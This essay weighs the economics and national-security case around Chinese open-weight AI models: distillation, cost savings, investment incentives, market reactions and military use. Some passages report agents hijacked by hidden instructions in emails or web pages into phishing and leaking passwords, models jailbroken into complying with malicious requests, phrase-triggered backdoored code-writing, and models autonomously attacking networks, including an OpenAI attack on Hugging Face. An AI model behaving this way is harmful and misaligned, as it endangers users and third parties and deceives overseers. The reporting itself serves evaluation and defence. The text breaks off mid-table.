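Even the larger sum would not all be a gain to the world, because the closed labs would lose in revenue what buyers saved. The world would gain only the difference in what the models cost to serve, plus the value of any additional use. Nagle and Yue assumed that people would use AI exactly as much as before, so their calculation leaves out additional use, which produced the whole net gain in the worked example.

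The buyers might not be better off, either. They may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability, someone to hold liable, or software they had built around one model's habits. If so, the $24.8 billion roughly measures what those things are worth to them, an interpretation Nagle and Yue offer themselves. Nagle told Eastwood that the estimate doesn't deduct the cost of switching. Quality may be another reason, since Interconnects argues that closed models have captured the most valuable knowledge work, where a benchmark score may be a poor guide to whether a cheaper model is good enough.

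But some buyers stay because they are mistaken. Nagle and Yue met companies that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, even though a company can run one entirely on its own computers. The savings would be real for such buyers. The study can't show how many buyers belong to each group, so the $24.8 billion is best treated as a rough upper limit on what buyers would have gained by switching at 2025 prices and levels of use.

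Chinese developers aren't responsible for all of the savings either. Most of the open models that beat closed ones were Chinese, but OpenAI's gpt-oss beat some too. Customers could also have saved some of the money by switching from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one.

### Who has switched

Closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in that study, but usage has changed a lot since then. Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

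| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US labs' closed models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Almost all of the fall in share came in the first half of 2026. Over the 18 months, the four labs' volume grew nearly fortyfold, while everyone else's grew more than two-hundredfold. This looks most like the last row of the worked example, in which the follower mainly serves new demand. But the labs might have grown even faster without cheap rivals. Chinese models are also only part of the other 77 per cent, which includes open-weight models from American developers, among them the four labs, and other companies' closed models.

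Token shares overstate how much spending has shifted to open-weight models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, finds that these models received about 15 per cent of customer spending, roughly a third of their share of tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that customers used closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. The 15 per cent share is still well above the 4 per cent that Nagle and Yue found in 2025, although the two figures are based on slightly different measures of revenue.

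OpenRouter's customers are also unusually sensitive to price. The site exists to make switching between models easy, and some of the models on it are free. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) lists Chub AI, a site for chatting with fictional characters, among the heavier users, with 17.4 billion tokens in a week of April 2025. Large companies more often buy directly from a lab. Nagle and Yue argued that this bias made their result conservative, because even people who had sought out a site for switching mostly stayed with closed models. The same bias exaggerates the shift in the 2026 figures, and the rest of the market has probably moved much less. *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) reported in July that businesses still overwhelmingly preferred closed models and that, by some measures, closed models' share of their spending was rising.

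Some well-known American companies use Chinese models, and a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times in November 2026 named three. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and officials have considered requiring it to disclose this. Airbnb said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones through American providers. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built their Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. These companies have added a cheap model for particular jobs without giving up American ones. A complete switch seems rarer, but Taboga mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

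Cursor's case also shows that part of the gain is wider choice. A company can build its own model on published weights and control the result, which an ordinary customer of a closed model can't do. Critics in Washington fear that Beijing wants American companies to become dependent on Chinese models of this kind. A company can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it has no right to the next version.

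### Researchers and poorer countries

Researchers need open weights for work that no API allows at any price. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that in papers using closed models, researchers almost always just prompted the models and studied the answers. To retrain a model or examine its internals, they usually need the weights. According to Nagle and Yue, the most powerful open models in 2025 came predominantly from Chinese companies, though researchers could use open weights from any country.

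The evidence for poorer countries is thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that few studies have measured the economic effects of advanced open-weight models anywhere. It cites a report from GitHub, the code-sharing site, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. The report also found a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub indirectly credits open AI tools for the growth, but interest in AI was growing quickly everywhere, so open models may explain only part of it.

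The worked example supports a better argument. The world's net gain in it comes entirely from people who would not pay $10, many of whom would be in poorer countries. The dollar figures probably understate their gain, because they measure a benefit by what someone will pay for it. A clinic with a small budget can pay little even for something that would help its patients a great deal.

Countries without a leading lab, rich or poor, also face no conflict between national and world welfare, because they have buyers but no lab profits to lose. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country such as Britain that pays foreign owners for its AI. He assumes payments of about an eighth of national output, and in the model foreigners gradually come to own about 70 per cent of the country's capital. Neither number is a forecast. A good AI model with free weights would reduce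 the payments, because the country would then pay only for chips and power.

The country that supplies the free model may gain influence. Nagle told Eastwood that countries with little to spend will turn to open models, and that American influence could decline if those models come only from China. He suggested that the United States invest in frontier models of its own to compete.

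## Whether imitation removes the reason to invest

The worked example left out the research the lab might have funded with the $800 it lost. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) raises this objection to Chinese distillation. American labs spend billions of dollars on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, which works only while others can't offer the same capabilities. On this view, Chinese developers who extract those capabilities and give them away are subsidising the world's AI users at the labs' expense.

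The general argument is that followers free-ride, because they benefit from research they don't pay for:

1. A frontier model is costly to develop.
2. A lab recovers most of the cost while nobody else sells a comparable model.
3. Fast followers shorten that time.
4. Labs therefore expect to earn less from each new model, and invest less.
5. The frontier advances more slowly and everyone loses, including the followers, who have less to follow.

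The argument that imitation removes the reason to invest applies equally to any close competitor, including an American one, because a follower that did all its own research would shorten the leader's time without a rival just as much as one that copied. When Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI each already had a better model, so K3 didn't end a monopoly at its level, though it could still reduce their income.

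### A payback example

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and stays useful for 12 months. After paying to serve it, the lab earns $0.5 billion a month while it is alone and $0.1 billion a month once a rival arrives. If the rival arrives after *L* months, the lab earns this much in total, in billions of dollars:

0.5L + 0.1(12 − L)

The total reaches $3 billion, the break-even point, when the lab's lead *L* is 4.5 months. These numbers and the alternatives in the table are invented. The alternatives change only what the lab earns after the rival arrives.

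| Monthly income after the rival arrives | Lead needed to break even | Result with a 4-month lead | Result with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 4.5 months | Loses $0.2 billion | Gains $1.0 billion |
| $0.2 billion | 2 months | Gains $0.6 billion | Gains $1.5 billion |
| $0.25 billion | None | Gains $1.0 billion | Gains $1.75 billion |

Even in the one losing case, the lab expects to earn $2.8 billion, so it could still develop a somewhat smaller model for less than that. The claim that labs will invest less is therefore easier to defend than the claim that they will stop investing.

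The model's useful life matters as much as the follower's lag. If another leading lab releases a better model after six months and customers leave, the first lab needs all six months without a follower just to recover its $3 billion. Keeping Chinese developers out of the market would not help it much.

The table also assumes that the lab would earn nothing if it didn't develop the new model. If its customers would instead keep paying $0.2 billion a month for the old model, out of habit or under contract, the new model adds only $0.3 billion a month, and only until the rival arrives. The lab then needs a lead of ten months instead of two. Income from loyal customers can pay for research, but it is a reason to do research only if those customers would leave a lab that stopped improving.

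### What economic theory predicts

Economists call the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep its appropriability. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why this share is usually low. Knowledge costs very little to pass on, so once it exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it for free. But then nobody would pay to produce it. Patents only partly solve this problem, because using knowledge reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow therefore expected private firms to do too little research, especially basic research, whose main use is to help other researchers.

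This supports the free-rider argument, but Arrow also argued that a secure monopolist has less reason to invent than someone who can sell an invention to a competitive industry. In the earlier worked example, buyers take 100 units at $10 and 200 at $2. Suppose every seller's cost is $10 a unit and an invention lowers it to $2. In a competitive industry the price was already $10, so the inventor can charge the sellers a royalty of $8 a unit on 100 units and earn $800. A monopolist with the old cost would have charged $14, sold 50 units and earned $200. With the invention it would charge $10 and earn $800, a gain of only $600. The monopolist gains less because the invention partly replaces profits it already had.

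Both sums are less than the $1,200 that the invention would be worth to society if the price fell to $2. If anyone could copy the invention at once, the inventor would earn nothing, but Arrow assumed for this comparison that the inventor could collect royalties. The comparison therefore shows that a lack of competition can weaken the incentive to invent, but it doesn't show that free copying is harmless.

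Inventors seem to keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. At that rate, a model that costs $3 billion would have to be worth about $136 billion to society for its developer to break even. Innovation continued over that period, so a small share can be enough if the total value is large. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, and a further fall in the share could matter. If the share halved, the same model would have to be worth $273 billion.

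Joseph Schumpeter, writing in the 1940s, took a more favourable view of monopoly than Arrow did, and many later economists have treated the profits of a temporary monopoly as the reward that draws firms into innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tried to reconcile the two views. In its model, the two firms in each industry are either level in technology or one step apart. More competition reduces what a lagging firm can expect to earn by catching up, so it tries less hard, which the paper calls the Schumpeterian effect. But competition also makes being level less profitable, so level firms try harder to get ahead, which is the escape-competition effect. Firms are level most of the time when competition is weak, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already strong, they are mostly a step apart, and more of it slows innovation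 down. As competition increases, innovation rises and then falls, in an inverted U.

Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5 per cent of sales. To check that competition was the cause, they used policy changes that had affected competition for reasons largely unrelated to innovation: privatisations, the European single market and the remedies that followed competition inquiries. The inverted U remained. It also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

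The model also covers imitation directly, because it includes a rate *h* at which a lagging firm catches up by copying, without doing any research. If level firms compete away all their profits and a leader keeps a share *π* of its revenue, each level firm's research effort is

n = √(h² + 2π) − h

Here *n* is the average number of advances a firm makes per period while it is level with its rival. Faster copying always lowers *n* because a lead doesn't last as long, which is the free-rider effect. But copying also brings the firms level more often, and in this model only level firms push the frontier forward. The model gives these results when *π* is one half.

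| Copying rate *h* | Research effort of each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 94% | 0.23 |

The frontier moves fastest with a moderate amount of copying, even though copying discourages each firm from investing. The periods are arbitrary units of time, so the table can't show how many months of lag would be best.

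The model also assumes, for convenience, that when a leader advances, its rival automatically learns the leader's previous step. A leader therefore gains nothing by pulling further ahead and stops doing research, which leading AI labs plainly have not done. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) presents an earlier, more general version of the model that allows longer leads. It still finds that a little imitation almost always raises growth and that too much lowers it.

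Nobody can say with much confidence where frontier AI lies on either curve. The leading labs still lose money because of research spending, so their profit margins are a poor measure of how hard they compete. The theory does rule out the simplest free-rider argument, that less copying always means more progress.

### Protection against foreign copying

When the imitators are abroad, stricter intellectual property protection can harm even the country that innovates. In *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights*, Helpman (1993) modelled a North that develops new products and a South that imitates them. He divided the effect of tighter protection on each region into four parts: its terms of trade, where goods are made, how many products are available, and how people spread their spending over time.

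Protection lets the North sell its products at monopoly prices for longer, which improves its terms of trade. But it also keeps production of older goods in the North, where labour costs more. Northern buyers pay higher prices, and the workers who make the old goods can't develop new ones. The North is worse off if these losses exceed its gains on exports.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of chips. A lab with no competition for routine work must use some of its chips to do that work. If customers switched to cheap open-weight models for it, the lab could use those chips for research. The parallel is imperfect because the lab buys its chips partly with revenue from customers, including those who want routine work.

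*In Support of the TRIPs Agreement* (Jakobsson and Segerstrom, 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion using a different model. TRIPs is the trade agreement that obliges countries to protect each other's patents and copyrights. In the model, stronger protection in the South increases both innovation in the North and technology transfer to the South, and Southern consumers are better off. The added transfer is an important part of the benefit, but it would be hard to reproduce in AI, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and Washington restricts exports of the best chips. Chinese developers who stopped copying would have few legitimate ways to obtain the same technology, so China, at least, would gain much less than the South does in the model.

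### What customers buy besides the model

In the payback example, the lab's monthly income after the rival arrived mattered most. For a real lab, that income depends on what economists call complementary assets, the things besides the invention that a firm needs to profit from it. Taboga lists what a lab sells along with its model. One item is the harness, a program that manages the model's instructions and calls it repeatedly until a job is done. Others are the tools the harness can use, such as a web browser or a company's database, and the search systems that supply up-to-date information. The list also includes the computers that run the model and promises about security, reliability and legal liability. Customers who use a rival's published weights don't get any of these with them.

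Switching suppliers also takes work. A company that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has connected it to its software and decided what the agent may access, and would have to do that again with a new supplier. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. A leading lab also learns from its customers' corrections and complaints, and rivals can't buy that information.

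Taboga compares this with the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Companies that sold software expected free alternatives to destroy their profits. Many turned to selling related services, such as support, security and hosting, and cheaper software increased demand for these. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now sells access to it on its cloud. Taboga concludes that competition from free software encouraged established companies to keep innovating. But he also notes that open-weight models come from companies that pay for very expensive training, not from volunteers maintaining a commons. If those companies can't recover the cost either, the supply of free models may shrink.

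Complementary assets make it more likely that a leading lab can pay for its next model, but they are weaker evidence that it will want to. Customers who stay because switching is troublesome will stay even if the model is mediocre, as in the version of the example where the lab needed a ten-month lead. The lab has a strong reason to keep improving when customers stay because its next model will probably be the best. Taboga doesn't separate these two motives, and most customers probably have some of each.

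The protection isn't permanent either. The leading labs' closed models have already lost much of their share of OpenRouter traffic. Taboga expects that serving capacity could stop being an advantage if Chinese chipmakers become competitive. He also warns that a lab that depends mainly on selling access to its model may lose its margins before it has built anything else to sell.

### How markets reacted to R1 and K3

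Share prices offer some evidence of which companies investors expected to suffer. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3. For R1 he used 24 to 27 January 2025, because markets reacted only after several days, and for K3 he used 15 to 17 July 2026.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
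| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about costs. If a developer could train and run a strong model so cheaply, the world might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. K3 was not especially cheap, so it was mainly news that one more company could supply a nearly frontier model at the usual price. That was worst for companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax, which sell similar models and little else. Alibaba and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have many other businesses, and Xiaomi's shares rose by 3.9 per cent.

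If this is right, a new follower threatens other followers more than it threatens the leaders. That would weaken the free-rider argument as a claim about the leaders' incentives, but the argument may apply to the followers too. Z.ai, like the leaders, has to pay for its next model, and K3 may have shortened the time it had to earn that money from GLM-5.2.

Some of the figures fit less well. Alphabet has more complementary assets than almost any other company, yet its shares fell by more than Nvidia's after K3. A diversified company's shares would also fall less than Z.ai's even if its AI business suffered just as badly, because AI makes up less of its value. Z.ai's shares had risen steeply before K3, so they had further to fall.

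OpenAI and Anthropic have no listed shares, so Taboga uses futures tied to their expected flotations, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. OpenAI's fell by 5.0 per cent and Anthropic's by 1.8 per cent, but he cautions that few people trade them and their prices may be unreliable. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reported that shares in SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell by 9 per cent on 17 July.

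Taboga warns against attributing any of these changes to a model. Both windows were during earnings season. The July window also overlapped with a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran and with a wider fall in chip shares, which Gordon says had begun before K3 appeared. Other news could also have pushed prices up, so the models' effect could have been larger than the falls. And a share price reflects all the profit that investors expect, while the free-rider argument concerns only the extra profit from developing another model.

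### What labs and their backers have earned and invested

Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, reported that the largest technology companies had only increased their investment in AI after R1. They cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that these companies could together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Nvidia's revenue also kept growing, contrary to investors' fears after R1.

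Customers have also kept paying OpenAI and Anthropic, which together take in $105 billion a year. That is about 350 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which was $300 million in June, according to Taboga. Investors still seem willing to finance the follower. In the days after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock-market listing that would value it at about $30 billion, or 100 times that revenue.

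These figures count against the strongest version of the free-rider argument. Eighteen months after R1, the companies that pay for frontier AI had not concluded that followers made the investment pointless. But the labs' revenue is not profit, and much of the investment is a bet on future earnings that may not come. Some of the spending on data centres also doesn't depend on who leads, because they can serve anyone's models, including Chinese ones.

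Rising investment doesn't prove that imitation is harmless, because investment also depends on how valuable people expect AI to become, and those expectations rose over the same period. Suppose that spending doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion but would have reached $250 billion without followers. Imitation would then have prevented a fifth of the investment, but the published figures would show only growth. Imitation may also have increased investment, if labs spent more to stay ahead of DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would be more informative to compare what labs spend on skills that rivals can easily copy with what they spend on skills that are hard to copy, but the labs don't publish those figures.

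Imitation can also change what labs spend their money on. DeepSeek's R1 showed users the reasoning behind its answers. Leading labs now often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most useful material for anyone training a competing model. Taboga thinks this makes distillation more expensive without making ordinary use more expensive. Taboga is right about the price, but customers have less information when they want to know why a model made a mistake. Just Security describes other defences at Anthropic, including software to detect signs of distillation in customers' requests, stricter checks on accounts, and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. All of this takes engineers and computing power that could have gone into better models.

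A lab can go further and keep its best model off the market. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an inventor who can't stop buyers from reproducing an idea may prefer to use it alone, which wastes much of its value and may not pay the inventor well. A leading lab has an unusually good use for a model it doesn't sell, because the model can help develop the next one. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a few enterprises, though a lab may also restrict a model for fear of misuse. A lab that withheld models to avoid imitation might keep investing as much as before, but the public would wait longer to benefit and followers would have less to learn from.

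## The case that a close rival is a security problem

The worked examples so far included what buyers save and what labs lose, but not national security, which prices also leave out. A company that saves $100,000 a year by switching to a cheap model will switch even if the model is so easy to hack that the company's customers and suppliers can expect to lose $150,000 a year. The buyer and seller both benefit, but the country is $50,000 a year worse off. Economists call the $150,000 loss an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and the price doesn't include it.

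Cheap AI could improve the American military and still leave the United States less secure, if it improves China's military more. Suppose American military capability is 60 on some common scale and China's is 40, and cheap AI raises them to 63 and 48. The American share of the total falls from 60 per cent to just under 57, and in a conflict that share may be what matters. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains.

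The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the two kinds of value in a formula for what a country gets out of an AI race:

(1 − p)(Y + χZ) − c

Here *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *c* is the cost of development. *Y* is what the country gains from surviving, whatever its position, *Z* is the value of strategic control, and χ is the country's share of that control. Both countries can have *Y*, but their shares of control add up to one, so one can gain control only if the other loses it. In Gan's illustration *Y* is 1 and *Z* is 4, which makes ten percentage points of control worth 40 per cent of *Y*. He says that no evidence guides the choice of either number. Anyone who thinks *Z* is small can largely decide the question on the savings to buyers, but if *Z* is several times *Y*, even large savings may not make up for losing a modest share of control.

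Neither idea implies that every sale is harmful. When Airbnb uses a Qwen model run by an American provider to answer its customers, China's armed forces get nothing they couldn't have had by downloading the same weights. Anyone making the security case therefore has to show how a Chinese model leads to a particular harm.

### Military and intelligence use

The argument about military use goes as follows:

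1. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses models from commercial Chinese developers.
2. Better models make the PLA more dangerous to the United States and its allies.
3. The closer those developers are to the frontier, the less time American forces have before the PLA gets the same abilities.
4. A close follower therefore weakens American security, even if it sells nothing in the United States.

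There is good evidence that the PLA wants commercial AI. Hundreds of civilian companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry are involved in its AI purchases, according to SCMP's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says*. One of them, a drone maker in Chengdu, sold the PLA a full combat system.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset. PLA units asked for software to detect ships and submarines, recognise people by their faces and gait, make deepfakes and help commanders choose targets. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for tools to counter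 American strengths at sea and in space. The PLA may also want AI advice for its commanders because it distrusts its officers' judgement.

The 9,000 requests are weaker evidence about frontier models than they may appear, because "AI-related" covers autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and data collection as well as language models, and the last request predates DeepSeek's R1. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many were probably trials. The collection excludes classified documents, so the true number could be higher. The requests show only what the PLA asked for, and Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell how much of it worked or entered service.

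More recent requests name the models in this dispute. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Others were for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and for a model to use in "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui wanted a hacker training ground that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration".

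These requests support the first premise better than the third. One PLA laboratory planned to use a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of that DeepSeek model. At least some of the PLA's work therefore doesn't require models near the frontier, and would continue unchanged if China's lag doubled.

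Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the state that controls it can field that ability in weeks. If a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own. Anthropic also fears for people in China and other authoritarian states, because repression has always needed human enforcers, who can be too few or unwilling, and powerful AI may make them unnecessary.

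Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. Its main example of repression, the surveillance of Xinjiang, depended on facial recognition and biometric data collection. China is a leader in facial recognition, and an American lead in language models did not prevent its use there. Anthropic claims that frontier models would make such a system cheaper and more pervasive, which is plausible but a forecast.

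The main reply is that armies fight with what they have put into service. Suppose the American labs are *L* months ahead, and that a new model takes *A* months to reach American forces and *B* months to reach the PLA. American forces then have the ability first by

L + B − A

months. With a seven-month lead, 24 months for American adoption and 12 for Chinese, the result is −5, so the PLA has it five months earlier despite the American lead. The figures are invented, but the formula shows what the reply does and doesn't establish. A slow military can waste its country's lead. The lead still counts month for month, and with a 24-month lead the same American forces would be a year ahead. If adoption really takes weeks on both sides, the lead decides almost everything.

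Nobody has published good figures for *A* and *B*. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many defence experts worried the PLA was behind in both developing and fielding AI. By March 2026, according to The Decoder, CSET researchers still gave the United States the advantage in computing power and operational experience, but thought that slow procurement and disputes with companies such as Anthropic were weakening that advantage. Probasco and colleagues conclude that better American models don't guarantee that the American military will use AI better. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that China could make up for weaker models by deploying near-frontier ones faster.

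A gap of a few months probably matters most in hacking. An attacker can use a flaw from the moment a model finds it until someone fixes it, and needs no new ships or aircraft to do so.

### Dependence on Chinese models

Other critics worry about the risks to people who use Chinese models. The Party has power over Chinese developers, so anyone who relies on their models may give Beijing a way to read private data, slant information or interrupt work. The extent of these risks depends on where the model runs.

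*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused DeepSeek's app of sending users' data to China and covertly censoring answers as Chinese law requires. The app is a hosted service, so every question goes to the developer's computers. But when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the published weights itself on rented cloud chips, so it did not need to send DeepSeek anything.

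| Risk | Developer's own app or API | Weights on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the developer | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes, and the developer can change them at any time | Yes, but users can test and retrain the model |
| Outsiders hijack the model | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and possible to add later | Possible, but fixed at release |
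| Developer cuts off supply | Yes | Only of future versions |

American hosting therefore deals with the data problem but not with weaknesses in the model. One such weakness is vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In tests that CAISI published in September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The attacker could be anyone, so this is evidence of poor security and not of Chinese control. The harm is also a clear externality, because the people whose passwords leak didn't choose the model.

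DeepSeek's models also remain censored when they run on American servers. CAISI found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, put them at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

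Language made a larger difference with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On a newer set of questions, whose scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Chinese speaker in Taiwan or California who used the model for news would be much more exposed to this slant than an American programmer, who would seldom notice it. The scores can't show how much of the slant the developers intended, since a model trained on text from a censored internet would pick up some of it anyway.

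Bias matters more when a government takes advice from the model. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined DeepSeek's answers on foreign policy and recommended that security agencies keep testing models and retrain them with expert-chosen examples. Published weights make that retraining possible. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out that users can remove both the propaganda that Beijing requires and the safeguards.

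Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. A developer could in principle train a model to write secure code except when a request contains a certain phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would see nothing wrong, and inspecting the model's billions of weights would be unlikely to reveal the behaviour. None of CAISI's findings is evidence that a Chinese developer has done this. Hiding such behaviour in a model with published weights would be risky, because the evidence would remain public permanently and discovery would ruin the developer's sales abroad. A government might accept that risk for a valuable enough target, so a defence contractor has more reason to worry than a shop.

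Countries can also become dependent through infrastructure. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, using older chips and cheap models that are good enough, which gives Beijing influence there. But those countries would depend on someone else either way. When Washington put export controls on Claude Fable in 2026, customers abroad had no copy of their own to use. A country without a leading lab depends least on others if it has weights it can keep and somewhere to run them.

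### Open weights without effective safeguards

The danger of misuse comes mainly from publishing a model's weights and has little to do with the Chinese government. Once the weights of a capable model are public, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. If the model then helps attackers more than defenders, the harm falls on other people rather than on the developer.

Chinese developers have done less than American ones to prevent misuse. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also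 cites an independent assessment in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than the leading American models.

The comparison with American models overstates what better safeguards could achieve for open-weight models. Even if such a model refused 92 per cent of malicious requests at release, anyone with the right skills could retrain it to comply. Good safeguards stop casual misuse and protect the hosted version, but the model's ability matters more than its safeguards when an attacker is determined.

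On ability, the joint test of Kimi K3 gives reason for concern but not alarm. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from developing attacks, and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and got it inside. If its one success in ten on the simulated network means a 10 per cent chance each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

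1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 65 per cent for ten attempts and 90 per cent for 22. An attacker running downloaded weights pays only for computing time, and nobody can close the account. But one success in ten is a rough basis for an estimate. The simulation also contained a deliberate path for the attacker and had no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network a few failures might be enough to alert the defenders.

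GLM-5.2 was already free to download when K3 appeared, so K3's release added danger only to the extent that attackers can do more with it than with GLM-5.2. Semafor judged in July that Chinese open-weight models weren't yet capable of much damage but could be later, and that governments should prepare for this because a ban would be futile.

Open weights also help defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. The attacking models were American, and an American open-weight model as capable as K3 would be just as useful to a criminal, because misuse depends on a model's ability, who can get it and what it refuses to do. The developer's nationality matters mainly for the remedy, since American law can bind OpenAI far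 more easily than Moonshot.

The lag gives defenders time to fix security flaws. UK AISI estimates that defenders with the best closed models have four to seven months before anyone can download something comparable. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A shorter lag leaves defenders less time to find flaws and users less time to install the fixes.

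### Lead time and safety

A close rival may also leave the leading labs too little time to be careful:

1. Making a powerful model safe takes time, and a lab that takes that time releases later.
2. A leader can afford to wait only while its rivals are behind.
3. A shorter lag leaves it less time to wait.
4. A close follower therefore makes a dangerous release more likely, even if its own models harm nobody.

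Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to push companies into releasing models sooner and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. Exaggerated claims that the race is close can do the same harm if people believe them. thezvi observes that those who announce that China has caught up often want to argue against any AI regulation.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). The usual objection is that a government that restrains its own labs may lose the lead to a foreign programme.

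Gan tests that objection with a model of one leader and one follower. The follower advances through its own research at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn and slows down, so it needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests. Suppose that the follower had been keeping pace, that its own research speed is constant, and that a share *s* of its progress came from the leader. Gan's catch-up formula then simplifies to

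lag × −ln(1 − s) / s

For a lag of six months, the results are:

| Share of progress learned from the leader | Months to catch a leader that stops |
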